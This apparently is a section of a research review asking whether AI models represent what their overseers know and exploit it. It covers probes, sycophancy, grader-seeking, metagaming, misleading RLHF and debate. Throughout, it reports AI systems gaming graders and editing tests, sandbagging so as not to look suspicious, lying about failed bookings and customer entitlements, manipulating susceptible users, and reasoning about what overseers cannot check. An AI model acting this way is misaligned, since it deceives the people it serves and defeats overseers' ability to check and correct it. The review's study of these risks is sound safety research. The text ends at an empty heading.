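Part of an overseer's knowledge works this way. Like Sally, a code reviewer who has not seen the latest change to a file has an outdated belief about what it contains, and an assistant could work this out from the project's records. GPT-5's results suggest that some models could also arrange what such a reviewer sees.

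Her expertise is different, because she can read a line of code without recognising the timing bug in it. Yi and colleagues make a similar point with a Picasso portrait, in which a human recognises a face at once but an alien who has never encountered a face might see only geometric shapes. A record of what each looked at would not show this difference.

Some of the tests do require a model to guess what a person's background has taught them. In the coordination game, a model has to judge which word a surgeon would think of. Yang and colleagues' definition of what a character cannot know covers social position and personal experience as well as location. But someone's profession, like any group they belong to, is only a rough guide to their expertise.

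Story characters also tend to either know a fact or not, and the test's designers decide which. The reviewer's knowledge is a matter of degree, and she may misjudge it. To check an assistant's estimate of her expertise, researchers would have to observe which mistakes she catches instead of asking her to rate herself, as in the ExPerT study.

Unlike a story character, an overseer can give a model evidence of what she knows by asking questions, commenting on some faults while overlooking others, and giving what may be thousands of verdicts during training. Scores on short stories may therefore overstate how well a model can judge what an unfamiliar reviewer knows, but understate how well it could learn this about a reviewer after seeing many of her decisions.

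## Whether models represent the overseer and act on it

An AI system that works with a real overseer, such as a code reviewer, could internally represent her attributes (she has a degree in computer science), her wishes (she hopes to release the program on Friday) and her knowledge (she can't recognise timing bugs). It could represent any of these without the others. It couldn't be sure from her degree which bugs she misses, or from her hope for good news whether she would notice bad news. Researchers have mostly looked for representations of attributes and wishes, and have done little work on whether models represent what an overseer knows.

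### Reading attributes with a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the user is a child. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

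Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about the attribute.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 of them, with instructions such as "This human user is a male". They ended each conversation with the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probes on the activations at its last word. On conversations held out of training, the best probes identified the user's age group with 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and socioeconomic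 status with 97%.

These accuracies don't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes to see whether its answers change. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and Chen and colleagues pushed the activations along it. They used 30 questions for each attribute, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then asked GPT-4 which of two answers came from steering towards, for example, "female" and which from steering towards "male". When the steering used a second set of probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's last message, GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

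Some of the changes would be hard for a user to spot. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports similar directions in several open chatbots.

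### What the wording gives away

A probe can score well simply because the conversation gives away the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as short sequences of words or characters. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full text, which Garg sets to 1 for these probes. The useful measure is how much of the space between the two the probe covers:

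U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known probes do well on this measure. One set was trained to tell true number comparisons from false ones, then tested on translations between Spanish and English. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier with the same training scored 0.49, so U is 0.94.

The probes for user attributes do not clearly beat a text classifier. The classifier scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and all of Chen and colleagues' main probes fell within its margin of error. Accuracy rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But deeper layers may simply put cues from the text into a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

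The problem is mainly that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to display the attribute, so almost any reader could pick it up. A model would produce high probe scores on them whether it represents its users or merely processes their words. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out. A harder test would make these two possibilities easier to tell apart. The text classifier's score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

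Garg's comparison leaves the steering results intact. Those results show that pushing the model's activations in a certain direction changes its answers, but not that the model normally places each user along that direction and answers accordingly. Pushing the activations far enough towards poverty might change the model's advice about flights even if it normally didn't estimate the user's income.

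### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A model's assumption about a user can also be wrong, and a probe trained on the user's real attributes may then miss that assumption. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore look for revealed beliefs, the assumptions that show in a model's later answers, in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research group Transluce. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

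They read such assumptions from activations using a decoder of the kind that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) developed in *LatentQA*. This decoder is a copy of the language model that receives activations in place of part of its text and learns to answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can ask it about a new attribute instead of training a new probe.

Choi and colleagues trained decoders for two versions of Llama 3.1. In a typical training example, the model's instructions include the fact that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question, so it cannot copy the answer from the instructions. The researchers also discarded examples where the model's reply didn't fit the user attribute in the instructions.

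They then tested the smaller model's decoder on real conversations. It matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual gender did. This suggests that the decoder picks up what the model assumes, even when the assumption is wrong. However, the researchers didn't compare the decoder with a classifier that reads only the text, so Garg's objection may apply here too.

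The causal tests are stronger evidence. In one, the researchers adjusted the model's activations until the decoder changed its answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether the model now treated the user as Lebanese. This often worked with a decoder that read all the model's layers, but worked poorly with one that read a single middle layer, even though the two were about equally accurate. In another test, the researchers used a separate method to find 14 neurons linked to France and strengthened them. The model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, although it had not been trained on such edits.

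A decoder is itself a large language model, so its answers are hard to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the decoder's input to a short list of concepts, at most 16 out of 32,768 for each word or word fragment, so people can look up which concepts led to an answer. With enough training, this decoder identified users' gender and age about as well as one without this limit. The concepts can be unexpected. In one case where the instructions implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis.

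Choi and colleagues warn that a model that tracks what a user knows might give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check them. Their definition of an attribute includes knowledge of a particular fact, but their main tests concern attributes such as gender, country, religion and occupation. They didn't use a decoder to check anything like whether the model expects a particular reviewer to notice a particular bug.

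### What a user believes

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models represent their overseer. It looked for users' beliefs in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5-mini played users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure about one of 121 claims, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. After several exchanges about something else, each user returned to the subject with a neutral question. A probe reading the model's activations at the end of that question identified the user's belief 82% of the time. A text classifier based on word frequencies reached 58%, and guessing would give 33%.

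The probe's accuracy seems to exceed the baseline, but the same kind of text classifier reached 86% on the user's first message, which hinted at the belief. That is higher than the probe's accuracy at the end of the conversation, so the probe's accuracy alone is again weak evidence.

Kamdar's next, more informative test stopped the model from attending to the first message while it processed the end of the last one. The probe's accuracy fell to about 40%, but a second probe, which predicted whether the claim was really true, stayed above 80%. So the model apparently retrieves what the user said when the subject comes back, and processes this separately from whether the claim is true.

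Kamdar could not reliably change the model's answers by steering its activations, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information. The directions for different claims had little in common, which suggests that the model has no general "the user believes this" direction that a researcher could steer. The experiment also covered only beliefs that users had revealed in the conversation. A reviewer who has never heard of timing bugs would not reveal that, but a human simulator would still have to predict her conclusions.

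### What a user wants

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users instead of giving them an honest assessment, offers evidence on whether models represent users' wishes and act on them. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that sycophancy results partly from models' mistaken assumptions about what users want. They had models rate users from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user is seeking validation, emotional support or information. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models, and used the probes to steer the models.

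When they steered a model towards the assumption that the user wanted validation or support, it generally gave more emotional validation. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced it. Steering directly against sycophancy also worked, but it lowered an automated score for answer quality by more than 50%, compared with about 10% at most for steering the assumptions. They take this as a sign that the assumptions help to produce the sycophancy. Contrary to their expectations, models steered to assume that the user wanted objectivity gave vaguer answers.

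The assumptions may come from conversations between people, which make up much of what models learn from. For a set of messages worded to invite reassurance, people thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement in 94% of cases when the message was to another person. When they imagined sending it to an AI system, they expected such support in only 58% of cases. The models' ratings were closer to those people gave for messages to another person.

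Only one of the nine dimensions concerns knowledge, namely whether the user has more information about the situation than the model. Steering the larger Llama model towards assuming that the user does made it less accurate on trivia questions, though Cheng and colleagues describe the effects on factual questions as small. The result makes sense if a model defers to someone it treats as better informed. A coding assistant with this tendency might drop a correct warning about a timing bug because the reviewer disagrees. But the assistant can't work out which bugs she would miss from a general assumption that she knows more or less than it does.

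### Whose wishes a model follows

Training rewards a model for doing what its grader wants. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues make a model believe that its grader and its developers disagree, then observe which one it follows.

The researchers first describe a fictional world in which, for instance, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and the model under test trains on them. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI systems behave, so the model has no example to imitate. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped,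 and both copies then do the same tasks.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They also found that they had to describe both the grader and the users, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake.

Let R be how often the model shows some behaviour f, such as using double quotation marks in code. The measure is

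gap = R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly matched the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

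They then tested o3 at four stages of training, all before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to follow the grader's coding style preferences rose as training went on, though the rise was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

The clearest results concern honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

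| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed the late model's behavior little, because it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it usually keep its word, even though the documents also said that its developers wanted the opposite. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

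Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. The nonprofit Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one feature of coding style, this version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

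The evidence on how the tendency develops comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the released o3 went through safety training that these versions lacked. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the results are hard to explain if o3 had only learned fixed habits that happen to earn reward, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader.

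Those beliefs are about what the grader rewards. None of the documents describes what the grader can detect, and a grader that rewards honesty may still miss a lie. Testing whether an AI represents the grader's knowledge would require documents that describe, for example, a grader that checks tests carefully but cannot recognise timing bugs.

### What models write about their overseers

Some of the reasoning that models write before they answer is about what an overseer can find out. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the story of a task (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Apollo Research). The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

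They followed this behaviour through the same part of o3's training. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% at the end, though its training had included no alignment tests. It never mentioned being in an alignment test during capability tests, but broader metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

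In one task, the instructions ruled out using code. The late version of o3 considered using it anyway because the overseers might not know, but decided against it after reasoning that they could inspect the conversation. In another task, the model had to answer a survey in private and then give a copy of its answers to a safety board. It inferred from the instructions that the board "can't check" and concluded, "So we can lie", but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

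Here the model reasons about the board's knowledge by working out what the board has and hasn't seen. These are selected examples, however, and more metagaming did not mean more misconduct. In the survey task, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour ended close to where it started.

Later training sharply reduced metagaming in some tests but not in others. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the late version and the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in the first test or had only stopped writing it down. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

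A model's activations can reveal some of what it does not write. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Probes could also distinguish tasks that were easy to hack from other tasks. A task is easy to hack when its grader misses things, so this distinction comes close to a representation of what an overseer misses. But the probes may be picking up features of the task, such as test files the model can edit, rather than an estimate of what the grader knows.

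They also cite a case of a model finding out what a checker tests and another of a model anticipating what a person would conclude. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Claude Mythos Preview gained access to correct answers it was not authorised to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To act this way, a model needs some idea of what overseers can see and what would make them suspicious, but it does not have to judge a reviewer's expertise.

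## Whether training with a less informed evaluator makes models misleading

A model trained to win approval from people who can't fully check its work may get better at winning it without getting better at the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using evaluators who had too little time to check fully.

### Evaluators short of time

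In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was based on about as much testing as evaluators did. The researchers counted a program as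 truly correct only if it passed the full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their outputs afterwards, including many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
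| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

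Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with accurate rewards, given only for a right answer or for a program that passed every test. This time accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the misleading effect came mainly from the gap between the reward and real correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The programming task gives the cleaner comparison because only the number of tests changed. In the question task, the accurate reward ignored the arguments, so training didn't reward convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

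None of this requires the programming model to model its evaluators. It never encountered them in training, and its reward depended only on two simple tests per problem. A program that handles easy inputs and fails on hard ones earns that reward, and it will also satisfy a student who tries easy inputs. Selecting for reward can produce this match on its own, as it did with the evaluator who read only the first three steps of each solution. Unreadable code earned no extra reward, so the unreadability was probably a side effect.

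The size of the effect is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

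The original paper's summary of its training data doesn't list the passage as an input for the question task. It lists only the question and answer options for the model, plus the answer and argument for the first reward model. If the passage was in fact missing, the model could not look up the answer and the reward model could not check quotations. Training would then have rewarded invented evidence far more than a time limit on human evaluators would. The comparison with accurate rewards still supports the view that a flawed reward was the cause, but the percentages in the table are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

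### Models that tell susceptible users apart

In an earlier experiment that Carroll helped lead, models did learn to mislead the users who rated them. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on ratings from users played by other language models. After each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

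In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot. Susceptible users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit, while the others preferred good advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with everyone else. One trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money, and gave advice on avoiding notice.

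This behaviour is hard to find by testing a model on typical users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

To earn the highest ratings, the model had to tell the two groups apart, but it did not need to understand why they differed. Williams and colleagues replaced the notes about gullibility with details that revealed a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, which it could do just by responding to the word "red", and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

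Another version removed the cues, so both groups began with the same information and the same message. The model could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. This is closer to inferring something about the user, but the model may only have reacted to encouraging replies. In either case, it was learning what users would approve of rather than what they knew.

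In a second setting, users did lack information. They asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel or tickets, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in theory, using an agent that hides errors from someone who sees only a log. None of the users could see the error, so the chatbot could learn to tell them all the same lie.

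Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the lie by having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This filter had access to the tool's errors and was told that users did not. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this tactic despite having the relevant information, much as the code reviewer can read a line without noticing its timing bug.

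The users were simulated, and some settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Targeting may also be less of a danger with paid raters than with users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. An exception is when raters reveal something about themselves in conversation with the model.

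### Claims that shoppers cannot check

A shopping assistant can likewise use the same tactic on every customer if none of them can see the product information it has. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that helped people choose between three products. Shoppers could see only the prices and had to ask the assistant whether a product had a feature they needed, such as an 8K screen.

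The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. It was told that the product had the feature, told that it did not, or not told either way. The shopper was equally uninformed in all three cases. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
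| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of an unsupported positive claim increased by a factor of about 21 when the assistant didn't know the truth, and by a factor of about 16 when it knew that the feature was missing.

Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts or had merely stopped reporting them. They measured its belief p that a statement was true from the probability it gave to that answer in a multiple-choice question. They then compared p with y, which is 1 if the model told the shopper that the statement was true and 0 if it told the shopper the opposite. Their "bullshit index" is

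BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest model has a correlation near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that the model had become less committed to saying what it believed. It was not completely indifferent, since it still made fewer positive claims when it knew that the feature was missing.

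After RLHF, the models also made more use of paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. The estimated harm of paltering to the shopper also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale where a purchase that fails the shopper's requirement scores −1 and the best purchase scores 1.

A simple habit of giving good news could explain the results. Researchers could test whether the assistant tracked the shopper's knowledge by telling it that the shopper can already see the list of features and checking whether the false claims stop.

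### Letting evaluators see the outcome

The models in that study came from an earlier experiment, which did vary the evaluator's knowledge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, to play both the shopper and the evaluator. In ordinary training, the evaluator gave its rating after the shopper chose but before learning whether the choice met the shopper's needs. In the alternative, hindsight simulation, the evaluator learned how the purchase turned out before giving its rating, for example whether the screen was really 8K.

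The method is meant to separate the rating from expectations the assistant has created. An evaluator who has to predict the outcome relies on beliefs that the conversation shaped, so the assistant can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. This no longer works if she rates the outcome itself. The outcome can even come from a simulation with some errors, as long as nothing the assistant says can influence them.

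During ordinary training, shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their choices fell below zero. When training used hindsight, both rose. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the assistant after the conversation and then a second time. Before the second rating, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while those who bought nothing received no new information.

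| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

This is the most direct evidence that a less informed evaluator can make a model misleading, because the two versions differed in what the evaluator knew when it gave its rating. The first row of the table is also encouraging, because it shows that people liked the more honest assistant about as much as the other one at the end of the conversation.

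The experiment does not show that either assistant represented the evaluator's knowledge. The same false claim received a high rating in one kind of training and a low one in the other, and that difference is enough to explain the assistants' different habits. Hindsight also works only when the outcome reveals the fault. A shopper finds out quickly that a screen is not 8K, but a timing bug may not cause a failure until months after the code reviewer has rated the code.

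### Agents that know what a customer is owed

A false claim can come from ignorance, as many of the shopping assistant's did. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a test that first checks whether an AI agent knows the truth. The agent handles customer service in areas such as refunds, rental deposits and debt collection. Before any conversation, it reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The researchers score it for deception only on cases where it answers this question correctly.

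The agent then talks to a customer played by GPT-4o-mini. In the main condition, a private note gives the agent a reason to deny the claim, for instance that refunds to customers' cards will count against its performance, but does not instruct it to lie. In a second condition, the agent has instructions to deny the claim and invent a reason. In a control condition, it has instructions to follow the policy.

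Averaged across the 18 models tested, agents lied in about a quarter of cases when they had only the incentive, and in about 69% when they were instructed to lie. In the control condition, no model with reported results lied in more than 2.1% of cases, so ignorance and carelessness explain little of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under the incentive, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half of cases. A typical lie was an invented rule that customers who had opened the package could receive only store credit. In about a third of the conversations with lies, however, the agent at some point mentioned the option the customer was owed.

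The check concerns the agent's knowledge, not the customer's. Every customer could look up the policy, but those who started with more trust in the agent were less likely to do so. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with low-trust customers and about 58% with high-trust customers. Yet the agents lied to both groups about equally often, whereas they would probably have lied more to the trusting customers if they had been estimating who would look up the policy. This is only weak evidence that they made no such estimate, because they were not told how much a customer trusted them and may have lied before the customer showed any sign of trust.

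The results so far describe finished models, so they do not show whether training on poorly informed feedback made them lie. The researchers also used the benchmark to train Llama-3.1-8B. Rewarding the outcome the company preferred had no clear effect on lying, which went from 51% of cases to 52%. Fine-tuning on conversations in which customers got what they were owed reduced it to 40%.

This seems to count against the view that a bad incentive in training always produces more deception, but it is not a strong test. The original model reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of its attempts, so training had few examples of it to reinforce. The agent could also obtain that outcome by issuing store credit itself, whether or not the customer believed its explanation. The reward therefore did not depend on anyone's ignorance the way an evaluator's rating does.

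In another experiment, the researchers selected training conversations by whether an AI judge had found a lie in them. After training, the model's lies in the control condition succeeded about 77% of the time, up from 41%. But their success rate was almost the same whether the researchers had selected conversations with or without lies, so a reward for lying cannot explain the increase.

### Telling the model about its evaluator

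Developers who know that their evaluators are unreliable could tell the model so during training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose adding a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered and ask the model to respond accordingly. They hope that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would want, and that the descriptions will stop it from treating flaws in the feedback it received as part of the task.

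In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted writing. Labels identified each text as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, and none was neutral. They then gave the model the new label "UNBIASED" and asked it to respond to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the pairs as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The correct labels evidently helped, but the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered only part of the even-handedness lost by training on slanted texts.

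The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check one-digit sums. A simulated user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility s, which determined how much the model earned by agreeing with a wrong answer:

- If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing.
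- If the user's answer was right, it earned 0 for disagreeing and the larger of 1 and s for agreeing.

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. The results varied widely, and the method worked in six of nine training runs but failed in the other three.

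The reward formula explains much of this result. If the values of s were spread evenly, their average was 1, so a model without labels earned as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. Checking the sums would not have raised its average reward. With labels, the model could learn to correct users when s was below 1 and agree when s was above 1. Training therefore included many evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the test only extended that pattern to a stricter evaluator. It did not cover the case where every evaluator in training rewards the same mistake.

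Unlike the earlier experiments, this one shows a model using information about its evaluator. The model's false agreement rose when the label described a more suggestible evaluator, while models trained with no labels or shuffled ones hardly responded to the label. The training is also a risk because it teaches a model to behave worse when it believes its evaluator is easily swayed. Harris and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method to optimise a model for weak oversight while preserving hidden faults.

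The labels describe political slant and suggestibility, so the experiments don't show whether labels about knowledge would work. Developers could label each verdict on a program by whether the reviewer understands timing bugs, then ask the model for code that would satisfy a reviewer who does. They would first have to know which reviewers understand these bugs. If none did, the model would have to infer what a better-informed reviewer would notice. It might instead imitate a very careful person, like the human simulator in the diamond example, and still be wrong about faults that no person would find.

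## Whether debate makes up for what the judge does not know

If none of the available reviewers understands timing bugs, developers might still get help from a second AI system that does. In debate, that system can win by pointing out what the first one left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided.

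### How debate works

Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

In one example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better, until Bob adds that an express passport takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a fact she didn't have. She never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debaters follow only the line of argument that decides the result. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The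 amateur can't evaluate their moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

Debate relies on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. If the premise holds, a debater that invents a fact or hides one will lose to an opponent that points this out, so honesty becomes the best strategy.

In the worked example from Moore and colleagues' MindGames, the persuader won only because it said nothing about the advantages of proposal B, the best proposal for the target. An opponent that wanted B would have disclosed those advantages, and the target would have chosen B. The opponent would have had reason to do this even if it didn't care about the target, as long as it knew something in B's favour and gained from saying it.

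In principle, debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about twenty such steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

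Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out. If one AI system gives her a statement x about a question q, she can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

This asks whether there is a statement that passes her check, and such questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with a statement y, she can settle questions of the form

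∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

When each debater makes one statement, the judge can settle whether the first debater has a statement that passes her check whatever the opponent replies. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, she can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) offers the proof as an analogy, since human judges don't work like this.

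### Consultancy as the baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measures what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right half the time. The paper describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the judge depends on one expert whose claims she can't check.

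This baseline is fairly easy to beat. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%, whereas a real model might answer most questions correctly. Some later studies therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If the consultant is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it also scores 75%, and debate has to do better than that to be useful.

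### Evidence the judge has not seen

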